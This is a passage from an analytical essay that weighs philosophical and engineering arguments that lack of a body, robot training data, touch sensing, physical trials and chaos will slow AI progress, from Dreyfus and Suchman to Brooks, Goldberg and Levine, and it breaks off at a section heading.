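OpenAI's agents may fail some short jobs because they misunderstand the situation. Long before language models existed, a philosopher, an anthropologist and a roboticist described such failures and attributed them to the machine's lack of a body or its poor access to the situation. Their examples were programs whose rules people had all written by hand, so the arguments may not apply to systems that learn from data. Few of the arguments include a prediction of how fast machines will improve.

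### Dreyfus and the jockey's mother

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked an idea of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. As Hubert and his brother Stuart later described it, the idea was that brains and computers both produce intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. Dreyfus borrowed an example from another philosopher, Charles Taylor, in which a bettor reads in the obituary column that a jockey's mother has died. He knows the jockey takes such things badly, so for once he bets against the form.

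A program that knew only each horse's age, jockey, record and competition might do better than the average bettor, Dreyfus conceded. But nobody files the fact that grief affects people's work under "horse racing". If the program instead retrieves everything connected with jockeys, men and horses, it gets facts about centaurs too. Dreyfus's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. To act intelligently in an open situation, an agent has to pick out the facts that matter.
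2. Any fact can matter in some situation, depending on what the agent is trying to do, so nobody can label the relevant ones in advance.
3. A program that handles facts one at a time must either check them all, and never finish, or exclude some, and occasionally miss the decisive one.
4. People avoid this choice because their needs, skills and bodies make some things stand out before they start to reason.
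5. A digital computer that follows rules therefore cannot match human intelligence.

Dreyfus did not think artificial intelligence was impossible in principle. He allowed that someone might build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like a human's.

Adding more rules doesn't help, because rules need further rules to apply them. Dreyfus (1998) gave the example of a rule for recognising plants that mentions leaves and bark. Recognising a leaf needs its own rule, which mentions "green" and "oval", and so on. At some point a person must recognise something without a rule. In a lecture the next day, Dreyfus described how learner drivers start with a strict rule, such as changing gear at a certain speed, and later learn to listen for a straining engine.

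Faster computers help little with the search for relevant facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program stores a million facts and can test a million combinations of them per second. Testing every pair takes about six days. Testing every group of three takes about 5,300 years, and the computer's speed would have to double about 18 times to cut that to six days. Each further fact in the group requires roughly another 18 doublings. Computing power could therefore grow exponentially for decades while the number of facts the program can test together rose only from two to four.

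According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus rejected the principle that more of the same will eventually solve the problem. This is his most direct conflict with the doubling trend. He thought the list of possibly relevant facts had no end, so his argument implies a limit on what rule-following programs can do. It gives no way to calculate that limit or when a program will reach it.

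### The frame problem

AI researchers had already met a narrower version of the difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. A robot that reasons in formal logic may know that pushing a box changes the box's position, but it can't conclude that the box is still red, or that the door is still open, unless someone adds a statement for each fact. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 properties, it would need up to 100,000 statements, nearly all about things that stay the same.

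Logicians shortened the list with a default rule that nothing changes without a reason. This doesn't solve the problem of relevance, because the robot must still recognise the reasons. For example, pushing a box doesn't normally change its colour, but it might if the floor is covered in wet paint.

### What learning changes

In training, a language model acquires numerical weights that determine how strongly each word of its input influences the next word it produces. It uses these weights instead of looking up facts one by one in a labelled store. The amount of computation depends on the size of the model and the length of the input, not on how many combinations of facts it might have considered. If someone gives it the racing form and the obituary together, it can connect them without first considering centaurs. The third step of Dreyfus's argument therefore doesn't apply to it, although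 someone still has to supply the obituary or have the model search for it.

Speech recognition is a good test of the argument because Dreyfus chose it himself. Machines of the time could recognize 20 to 100 sound patterns. Dreyfus pointed out that people hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect, and he judged further progress unlikely. Phones can now take dictation from almost anyone, using software that learned from recordings and resolves ambiguous sounds from the surrounding words. Listeners do need context, as Dreyfus argued, but he was wrong that using it requires a body.

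Dreyfus's own account of bodily skill is also much like reinforcement learning. A person waves a hand at random, happens to touch something, finds that this satisfies a need and repeats the movement. Dreyfus wrote that the only principle involved is "Do that again." Reinforcement learning uses a reward in place of the need.

Dreyfus later raised an objection that applies to trained systems. He argued that a neural network would generalise from its examples to new cases as people do only if it had something like human needs and a human body. Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, retells a story consistent with this objection, about a Tesla in self-driving mode that kept stopping abruptly at the same place, where a billboard showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign. The car had cameras, wheels and a trained vision system, yet it missed something obvious to any human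 driver. One anecdote can't show how common such mistakes are, or whether more training data would remove them.

Dreyfus and Simon also disagreed about the order of progress. Simon expected machines to do any human work within 20 years, but he expected flexible perception, handling and movement to lag well behind flexible reasoning. Dreyfus replied that the "higher" abilities might depend on the "lower" ones, so that reasoning could not get far ahead. Simon's date was much too early, but his predicted order has held up better, since AI systems without bodies have begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

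### Suchman's photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, reached her conclusions by watching people make photocopies. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) explains the commercial problem Xerox faced. Its customers could use only three or four of a copier's many functions, and competitors' machines had those too. More detailed instructions tended to overwhelm people, so Xerox turned to "expert help systems", computers that would guide the user through a job.

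The photocopier help system that Suchman (1985) studied in *Plans and Situated Actions* began by asking users about their originals and the copies they wanted. It then selected a plan for the job and displayed the steps in order. Sensors detected a few events, such as a cover closing or paper arriving in the feeder. To decide what to display, the system started from the last step of the plan and worked backwards until it found a condition that the user had not yet met. It could therefore skip completed steps without any record of what the user had been doing.

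Suchman filmed first-time users. Some worked in pairs, because two people working together explain to each other what they think is going on. The transcripts set the users' talk and actions beside the few events the machine could detect. In one session, two people wanted four copies of a multi-page document. The instructions were to load all the pages at once, but they loaded one, as they would have on an older machine.

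| What the users did | What the sensors detected | What the machine did next |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded only page one | A document in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to press Start |
| Pressed Start | The Start command | Made four copies and told them to remove the original |
| Took out page one | An empty feeder | Told them to remove the copies |
| Put in page two | A document in the feeder | Told them to remove the original |

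The users thought they had followed the last instruction because they had taken out page one and put in page two. They waited for the machine to copy page two, but it would not continue until they emptied the feeder. One of them had asked aloud, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who knew the machine would have spotted the mistake from that question, but the machine had no microphone to pick it up.

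Suchman calls this a garden path, because the users made a mistake and everything the machine displayed seemed to confirm that they were right. Another pair had the opposite problem. They wanted five two-sided copies from a bound document. The copier could only make these from loose pages, so the procedure was to make one loose set first and then copy that. When a single copy came out, the users decided something had gone wrong and stopped to fix a procedure that was working correctly. The machine had detected no fault, so it offered no help.

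Suchman's explanation starts from the premise that people work out the details of their actions from circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A plan made in advance has to leave those details vague, so it can guide an action, or describe it afterwards, but can't determine it. In the 1987 book based on the thesis, Suchman compares plans to maps and writes that it would be absurd to claim that a map controlled the traveller's movements (quoted in Svein 2023, *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*). The help system's designers had treated the plan as if it were the action, so the system interpreted everything users did as a step in its own plan, even when they were doing something else.

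This argument does not require the machine to have a body. Suchman could identify the misunderstandings because the film recorded what users said and did, and a current model with a camera and a microphone would have much of the same evidence. It would also have to use that evidence as people do in conversation, where a listener who is lost says "Who?" or "Huh?" and the speaker clears up the misunderstanding. Leading models still did this unevenly in Pu and colleagues' test.

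The argument implies that machines will do badly where they have little access to the situation, and better as their access improves. It doesn't imply a rate of improvement. It doesn't imply a ceiling either, because people cope even though plans don't determine what they do.

### Brooks's robots in layers

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, criticised the way AI programs represented the world. In a classic puzzle, a monkey must use a box to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks argued that:

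1. Which description of the world is useful depends on the task.
2. A stored description leaves things out and goes out of date, whereas the world is "its own best model".
3. A machine should therefore keep sensing its surroundings and connect what it senses closely to action.
4. Evolution spent most of its time on sensing and moving, which suggests that these are the hard part and that reasoning is fairly simple once they exist.
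5. The way to build an intelligent machine is from the bottom up, starting with simple creatures that work in the real world.

His first robot, Allen, put this into practice with three layers of control. In the lowest, every sonar echo acted as a push away from an obstacle, with a strength proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance. An obstacle one metre away pushed four times as hard as one at two metres, and the sum of the pushes set the robot's direction. The second layer added a push in a random direction about every ten seconds. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them, checking how far the robot had actually moved because the lower layers kept diverting it.

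Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry ran a similar program on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer attracted the car to moving objects, and another stopped it when something was too close. Together they made the car follow people at a short distance, although no part of the program described this behaviour. In the 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", Brooks wrote that "the state of the world determines the action of the Creature", a line quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. Brooks also admitted that simple parts were not guaranteed to always produce useful behaviour.

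The evolutionary premise is the weakest, because the time evolution needed to produce something is a poor measure of how hard it is for engineers to build. By Brooks's dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates 550 million years ago and humans 2.5 million years ago. About 84% of the history of life had passed before there were any vertebrates, and humans account for less than 0.1% of it. But photosynthetic plants took another billion years after the first cells, and that doesn't mean solar panels must take a comparable share of the history of technology.

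Brooks considered the opposite interpretation, that symbols were the crucial invention because evolution sped up after they appeared. He rejected it because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was reasonable evidence in 1990, but people had written the control rules for both kinds of robot. The comparison was between ways of organising a hand-written program, so it provides little evidence about trained ones.

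Some of Brooks's advice still applies to systems that learn. A robot policy that maps camera images to movements does not use the symbolic description he objected to. Coding agents follow a digital version of his advice when they reread a file or run a test instead of relying on an earlier description of the program. His claim that reasoning must be built on physical skill has held up less well, for the same reason as Dreyfus's. If physical skills are harder than reasoning, they might lag behind or improve more slowly, but there is no sound way to convert evolutionary time into a doubling time.

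### Situated action without a body

Suchman's and Brooks's arguments are distinct, because a machine can respond to its circumstances without having a body. In 1987 Philip Agre and David Chapman demonstrated this with Pengi, a program that played the video game Pengo. The player controls a penguin chased by bees through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. The bees move unpredictably, so a long plan soon becomes useless.

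Pengi kept track of things by their role in what it was doing, such as "the block I'm about to kick" or "the bee that is chasing me", and made no such plans. A fixed network of simple logic chose the next move from whatever filled those roles. When a different bee took up the chase, the same rule applied to it. A conventional program would have named each block and bee individually and searched for a useful combination. With 100 blocks and five bees, it would have had up to 500 pairs to consider at each moment.

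Agre and Chapman wrote Pengi's rules by hand, so the program is a counterexample to the claim that hand-written software can't act in a situated way. It doesn't refute Dreyfus, because the game contains only a few kinds of object, the programmers had already decided which relations between them mattered, and nothing outside the game could become relevant.

Simon returned to the dispute in 1993 with "Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation", a paper he wrote with Alonso Vera. Vera and Simon argued that Pengi and Brooks's robots were symbol systems. When a sensor detects an obstacle, it leaves a pattern inside the machine. Vera and Simon counted this pattern as a symbol because it stands for something outside the machine and leads to an action. They concluded that the traditional theory could account for situated action and didn't need replacing.

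The disagreement is partly about the word "symbol". Brooks was objecting to named objects in a general-purpose model of the world, which are very different from a one-bit signal from an infrared sensor. Vera and Simon's definition is broad enough to cover most computer programs, probably including trained neural networks. If they are right, computation can in principle produce situated action. That would be evidence against a ceiling that applied to every computer, but it wouldn't show how much computation or data a given skill needs, so it doesn't support any particular rate.

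### Words without senses

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad argued that if symbols get their meaning only from other symbols, none of them means anything to the system that uses them. He concluded that some symbols must connect to the world through the senses.

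Only some words need this direct connection. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can be told that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise one at first sight. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the basic categories from sensory input. His objection therefore applies to a model trained only on text, and is much weaker for one that also learns from images and sound. It implies a limit on a text-only model's understanding, which a developer might remove by adding sensors. The argument does not establish how well such a model could perform in the meantime, or how fast it would improve.

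In a 2023 lecture, "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?", David Chalmers argued that a being with no senses could still think, for instance about mathematics or its own existence. If such a being is possible, a language model's lack of senses doesn't prove that it can't think. Chalmers was arguing about what is possible in principle, and did not claim that senses are useless in practice. His conclusion also does little to answer the embodiment objection, because a being without senses might prove theorems but still couldn't do a physical task such as washing a glass.

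The sociologist Harry Collins holds that understanding comes mainly from taking part in a society and its language, and that an individual needs only a minimal body for this. In *Embedded or embodied*, Collins (1996) accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three essential faults underlying them. The debate often centered on Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and had never used her hands, and she had learned most of what she knew from books that others read to her, yet she spoke intelligently about the world. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings and a body that moved through space.

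Language models are a more extreme test than Madeleine, and their command of language suggests that a learner can get much further on words alone than Dreyfus expected. But part of Madeleine's case supports Dreyfus. Her knowledge of the world did not give her the use of her hands, which she acquired at 60, after she began to reach for things and explore them by touch.

### The objection restated for trained models

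Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, applied the objection to language models in a 2022 article, "What Is Missing from Contemporary AI? The World". Large models such as GPT-3 had learned from enormous amounts of text but had no presence in the world it described. Wooldridge regarded this as a basic limitation that more text would not remove. He directed the argument at systems trained on data, and it is much less clear how far it applies to agents that run programs, observe the results and try again, which GPT-3 did not do by itself.

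Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, dispute that scaling up models trained on fixed data will lead to general intelligence. They argue that an intelligent agent must understand how its actions affect the world and keep revising its beliefs, which it can only do by acting and learning from what happens. Language models learn from data that others have collected and then stop learning, so in their view larger versions will have the same defect.

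As evidence, Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment in which two kittens on a carousel received the same visual input. One controlled the movement while the other rode passively, and only the active kitten's vision developed normally. The result seriously challenges the idea that anything can be learned from enough passive data, at least for animals. But a developing kitten brain differs from a language model in so many ways that the experiment is weak evidence about what a model can learn from video.

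Paolo and colleagues define embodiment unusually broadly. Their definition covers anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from the results, including a router that adapts to network traffic. They even consider social media recommendation systems closer to embodiment than language models are, because those systems learn continually from how users respond. By this standard, a software agent could become embodied without touching a physical object. Such an improvement could extend METR's trend even if robots still couldn't load a dishwasher.

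Paolo and colleagues predict a ceiling for static models but don't say how high it is. Time horizons have multiplied since 2024, even though developers still do most of the training before they release a model. This growth doesn't refute the prediction, since the ceiling could be higher. Reinforcement learning has also made models less static, and it already supplies part of what Paolo and colleagues asked for.

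They also expect language models to be one component of an embodied agent, which would start with internet data and then learn from experience. The obstacles they list are practical. Robots trained in simulation can fail in reality, neural networks tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones, and powerful processors are heavy and hot for a robot to carry. By 2025 Brooks had also turned to a practical objection, that robots lack the touch data they would need to learn dexterity. Engineers can measure these obstacles from year to year, unlike the meaning of a symbol.

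## Physical and engineering arguments: data, touch, timing and unpredictability

Roboticists have proposed several mechanisms that would slow physical progress, and most include numerical estimates. The best known is the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do better at checkers than at perception and movement. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that animals have been sensing and moving for so long that natural selection has refined these skills until they take no conscious effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because their brains are still bad at it. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

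### Moravec's own forecast was a lag

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to match the human brain. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million regions of an image, ten times a second. A program needs a few hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes more than a billion instructions a second. Moravec scaled this up to the whole brain, which he called a risky extrapolation, and got about 100 trillion instructions a second. Personal computers in 1999 were a million times too slow to reach that speed.

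A factor of a million is 20 doublings. The computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s, so Moravec expected machines to catch up in two or three decades. This is the lag reading of the embodiment objection. Moravec also thought that robots capable of almost any simple chore might appear by 2010, using computers that ran only five billion instructions a second. Computers that fast were common by then, but such robots were not, so something besides computing power was missing.

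In the Normal Tech essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it comes from a biased selection of tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both, but AI researchers rarely discuss either. They concentrate on tasks where people and machines differ, which makes the two seem to have opposite strengths. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, through ideas that mostly dated from the 1980s.

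Vision is at least as old as grasping, yet machine vision improved suddenly. The age of a skill doesn't predict how fast machines will improve at it, which is also a problem for Brooks's version of the evolutionary argument.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Object recognition improved rapidly once researchers had both fast processors and a huge collection of labelled photographs. No comparable collection exists for movement. A robot policy has to learn from video matched with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the internet contains almost no such data.

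Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, estimates the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He explains the calculation in a podcast interview, A3's *Solving Robotics’ Hardest Problems* (2025). A person would need about 1.2 billion hours to read the material used to train a large vision-language model. That is 120,000 times the 10,000 hours that the start-up Physical Intelligence had recorded of people operating robots by remote control. Since 10,000 hours is roughly a year, Goldberg concludes that at current rates it would take about 100,000 years to collect a robot equivalent of ChatGPT's training data.

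Alibaba trained its Qwen 2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, according to Willison (2024). *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. Reading 18 trillion tokens at those rates would take 770 million hours, or 88,000 years without sleep.

Converting the ratio into a waiting time is much weaker, because it assumes that nobody ever collects data faster. Physical Intelligence collected its 10,000 hours in only six months, AI Engineer (2025) reports, and the largest public collection before that held about 3,800 hours. Closing a gap of 120,000 times requires about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years if the stock of robot data doubled every year. It would take 52 years if the stock doubled every 37 months, as new industrial robot installations in China did between 2011 and 2023. Goldberg told A3 that he doesn't expect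 closing the gap to take 100,000 years either.

An hour of reading may also be the wrong thing to compare with an hour of robot work, because successive moments in a robot recording are nearly identical. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, made this point to Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine preferred to compare robot data with the datasets used to train models on text and images together, and put the gap at one to two orders of magnitude, or between three and seven doublings. The estimates differ so widely because nobody knows how much data a capable robot needs.

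### Four ways to get more data

Remote operation gives the most accurate data, but eight hours of work yield only eight hours of recordings, as Goldberg complained in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

Simulation is far cheaper and works well for flying, walking and backflips, but not for handling objects, because friction and the way materials deform depend on details too small to measure. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

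YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video of people, but the images are flat, and computer vision can't yet recover the exact motion of fingers in three dimensions.

The fourth source of data is robots already in commercial use. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data in four years. When the company trained a new model on just 1% of that data, the model picked up packages more accurately than its predecessor, which had been trained in simulation. The drawback is that the data covers only parcels, not other household or industrial tasks such as handling laundry.

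It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* combines several of these sources in a more hopeful calculation. The target is two trillion tokens, as many as Meta used to train Llama 2. A robot that produces ten useful tokens a second would take over 6,000 years to record them. Idle time and worthless footage raise this to 70,000 years, or 70 years for a fleet of 1,000 robots. The post then assumes that every year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten of human video, and divides by ten twice to get 0.7 years, at a cost of about a billion dollars.

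Dividing by ten twice, once for simulation and once for video, is generous. One year of robot data, ten of simulation and ten of video make 21 years of data, not 100, and dividing 70 by 21 gives 3.3 years. Dividing by 100 requires simulation and video to make up for different shortages, which the post lists among its assumptions. If neither can teach a robot about contact, the estimate returns to 70 years for 1,000 robots, or seven for 10,000.

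Goldberg and Levine both hope for what they call a data flywheel. Robots good enough to sell would collect data as they work, the data would improve the robots, and more customers would buy them. This loop could make the supply of data grow exponentially. They disagree mainly about how soon it will start and how fast it will run. In September 2025 Levine gave 2030 as his median date for robots that can run a household on their own, while Goldberg told The Robot Report that robot butlers and surgeons would not arrive within ten years. Other roboticists are divided too. At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them formally debated whether data will solve robotics, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

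A better learning method could shrink the gap without any new data. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, compared with tens or hundreds of trillions for a frontier model. People can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, which suggests that the arm is already good enough for many jobs and that the software is the bottleneck. The robot arm example somewhat overstates how quickly people learn, because the operators have been using their own hands for decades.

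The data argument therefore supports a lag in robot capability if robot data grow as fast as AI's other inputs, and a slower rate of improvement if they don't. It gives no reason to expect a limit on that capability.

### Touch

Even a skilled remote operator can't feel what the robot is holding. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that present methods will fail mainly for this reason, however much data companies collect.

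Brooks argues that in each area where machine learning has succeeded, including speech, images and text, engineers already knew how to record the signal and prepare it for learning. Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split these into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image systems used networks that kept neighbouring pixels together and looked for the same patterns everywhere in the picture. Writing was already a way of storing language. But nobody knows how to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back. The robot makers Figure and Tesla train their humanoids largely on video of people at work, so in Brooks's view their data omit touch, the most important part.

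The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled the matches repeatedly and took four times as long.

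She still lit the match, presumably with little practice at working with numb fingers. The film is good evidence that touch makes people faster and more reliable, but weaker evidence that dexterity is impossible without it. But she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, so a robot with only a camera would be worse off.

Physical Intelligence's robots can fold boxes and laundry with simple two-fingered grippers. When Patel turned a pair of shorts inside out as a test, the robot turned them right side out before folding them. Brooks quotes an explanation from his colleague Benjie Holson that is consistent with Brooks's argument. Folding laundry is easier than buttoning a shirt because cloth is forgiving to fold, a camera can see whether the grip is right, and a precision of one to three centimetres is enough.

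Brooks's history is also open to question, because many newer image systems have replaced the specialised networks with general-purpose ones with less built-in structure. Careful preparation of the signal may therefore matter less than he thinks. But these systems still needed recorded images, and there is very little equipment for recording touch.

If Brooks is right, robots that learn only from video will improve only up to a point, and better sensors would let them improve further. Researchers at MIT have built a device that moves a robot hand in step with the operator's own and records what its touch sensors detect. Brooks considers this promising but expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years. His argument therefore supports a long lag for robotics as a whole. Brooks, Goldberg and Levine have all founded robotics companies, and each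 one's forecast suits the kind of product his company makes.

Better software won't remove the mechanical problems. According to Brooks, no one has made jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work, and the standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. Robots also can't shrink as transistors did, because they have to lift real loads. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports Brooks's guess that today's robots are at most about four times larger than necessary, so shrinking them might cut their price to a quarter. That would be two doublings of value for money, and any further savings would have to come from cheaper manufacturing.

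### Trials that run in real time

Physical trials run in real time, unlike simulated games of Go, and when a robot learning to wash real glasses breaks one, a person has to clean it up. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) notes that every physical sample involves wear, power and human supervision, and that nobody can copy hours the way they copy files. Remote operation is slower still because it takes up a person's time for every hour of the robot's, as Li writes.

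Chaotropy's *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling* gives two examples from outside robot training. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, choosing each batch from the results of the previous one, and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the one it started with. The engine of the Saturn V moon rocket needed about 3,200 full-scale firings, about 2,000 of them in a programme to fix one combustion instability.

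The obvious reply is to use many robots at once. At the Liverpool robot's pace of 86 experiments a day, a million experiments would take one robot 32 years but 1,000 robots only 12 days. This works only when the experiments don't depend on one another. An engineer who needs to see how one design fails before drawing the next can't test both at once.

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much such waiting matters. Suppose testing takes up a fraction f of each development cycle, and AI makes everything else s times faster. The whole cycle then speeds up by

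1 / (f + (1−f)/s)

If testing takes two weeks of a ten-week cycle, f is 0.2. AI that does the other work ten times faster makes the whole cycle 3.6 times faster. AI that does that work instantly makes the cycle five times faster, and further improvement in AI can't shorten it any more. If testing takes half the cycle, the cycle can get at most twice as fast.

This is the most convincing argument for a slower rate. If each cycle improved a robot by the same percentage, physical ability would still grow exponentially, but the doubling time would depend on how long the tests take. Faster software would shorten the doubling time only up to a point.

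The number of tests needed isn't fixed, however. Accurate simulation can replace many of them, as it has for walking robots, and data from past experiments can sometimes replace a huge number of new ones. Chemists spent decades working out protein structures one at a time, then an AI system trained on their results predicted the structures of nearly all of the 200 million known proteins. Physical trials limited how fast the training data could be collected, but after that they mostly stopped being the bottleneck.

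### Unpredictability and feedback

In a chaotic system, even an excellent model can't replace observation for long. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Let δ be the error in the first measurement, Δ the largest error a forecaster can tolerate, and λ the rate of growth. After time t the error is δe^(λt), and it reaches Δ at

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

The forecast is useless beyond time T. Its error doubles every ln 2/λ, so halving the initial measurement error δ extends the forecast by one doubling time, however small δ already was.

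If forecast errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast's useful range by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. If precision doubled every seven months, like METR's time horizon on the long-run trend, the range would grow by two days every seven months. Exponential progress in measurement would therefore extend forecasts only linearly. Weather forecasts have gained about a day of useful range per decade.

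Chaotropy tested this on a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, using IBM researchers' film of a real one. A forecast counted as good while it stayed within a tenth of the pendulum's total length of the filmed tip. Forecasts from fitted physical equations stayed good for a median of 0.91 seconds, and those from a small neural network for 0.50. Two runs of the equations, started from states too similar for the camera to distinguish, separated after 1.40 seconds. Any forecaster using that camera, however intelligent, could therefore add only about half a second to what the equations achieved. A camera ten times as precise would add roughly one more second.

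Chaotropy concludes that AI without sensors faces a ceiling. Under the formula, the range keeps growing, but further gains eventually require so many resources that there is effectively a ceiling.

An agent with sensors can correct its predictions by looking again. A dragonfly hunting an insect adjusts its course 30 to 70 milliseconds after the prey turns, and catches it about 95% of the time. Its prediction only has to hold until the next correction. For the pendulum, a tenfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by about a second, so errors double about every 0.3 seconds. If an agent corrected its estimate every tenth of a second, an error would grow by only 26% between corrections, whereas a forecaster who looked once would see it grow tenfold in a second. Chaos is therefore a strong argument against doing physical work from a plan alone, much as Suchman argued about photocopiers,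 but it is a weak argument against robots that keep observing as they work.

Reaction time matters for robots. Patel describes a tradeoff between the size of a robot's model, the length of its memory and the speed of its response. A larger model can hold more knowledge, a longer memory helps it keep track of a job, and a faster response lets it correct mistakes sooner, but all three compete for the same computing power. At the time, Physical Intelligence's model had a few billion parameters and about one second of memory, and it took about a tenth of a second to respond. Cheaper computing eases this tradeoff, so the doubling trend in chips helps robots directly, and this difficulty only delays their progress.

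Feedback can't help with decisions that nobody can correct afterwards, such as how hard to throw a ball or how to shape a rocket engine that hasn't been built. The only remedy is to try them physically, which can go no faster than the trials themselves.

### A hundred steps in a row

Clearing a kitchen might take a hundred actions. If each action succeeds independently with probability p and a single failure ruins the job, a job of n actions succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per action, a hundred-action job succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A robot that looks nearly perfect in a ten-second video can therefore fail most real jobs.

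The sum changes if the robot notices its mistakes and puts them right. If it recovers from a fraction r of its failures, the chance of completing the job becomes

(1 − (1−p)(1−r))ⁿ

| Success per step | No recovery | Recovers from half | Recovers from 90% | Recovers from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

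A clumsy robot that corrects 99% of its mistakes beats one that is right 99.9% of the time and never corrects any. Robots seem to pick up some of this ability to correct mistakes without being taught it directly. Levine told Patel about a laundry robot that accidentally picked up two T-shirts, found the second one in the way and threw it back in the bin. When a shopping bag tipped over, the robot stood it up again. The company had not deliberately collected data for either situation.

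A robot can recover only from mistakes it can detect and undo. Levine thinks this makes household work easier to learn than driving, since parents let a child wash dishes unsupervised but not drive. Goldberg distinguishes between tasks within each workplace. He told A3 that a warehouse can tolerate a robot that drops several percent of its parcels, but a dropped silicon wafer may cost tens of thousands of dollars, and spilled hot soup can injure someone. For soup, r is close to zero, so only the success rate per step matters.

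Compounding errors are compatible with exponential progress. At a 50% chance of success, the number of steps a robot can complete is about 0.69 divided by its rate of uncorrected failures, so each halving of that rate doubles the length of the job. But robots may need many halvings. Moravec found that industrial customers rejected mobile robots that made a serious mistake after a month of flawless work, and accepted them at six months. A robot that takes one step every ten seconds, eight hours a day, makes about half a million steps in six months. Going from one uncorrected failure in a hundred steps to one in half a million requires about 12 halvings. If they came every seven months, they would take about seven years, but the seven-month figure comes from software, and robot reliability might improve at quite a different pace.

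## Experiments on scaling up robot learning

Developers of language models could plan ahead because their models improved predictably. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. Some of these trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field. If robots improve in the same way, developers who know how fast robot data are growing can estimate when the failure rate will have halved the dozen times that Moravec's customers wanted.

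### From camera images to movements

Many of the robots in these experiments run a vision-language-action model. Developers make one by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from text and captioned pictures on the web, and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The model takes in the current camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", and outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk.

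The model learns by imitation. Let o be what the robot senses at one moment, ℓ the instruction, and a the movements that a human operator made next. Training adjusts the model to maximise the average of

ln π(a | o, ℓ)

where π is the probability the model gives to those movements. A language model learns to predict the next token in much the same way.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes Physical Intelligence's version. The model first writes a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates one second of movement in 50 steps. Each step sets 18 or 19 quantities, including the positions of two arms and the speed of the wheels, so one second of movement requires about 900 numbers. The model starts with random values for these numbers and refines them in ten passes. It chooses each subtask from what the cameras currently show, so it has no stored plan for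 the whole job.

### The bitter lesson and its reach

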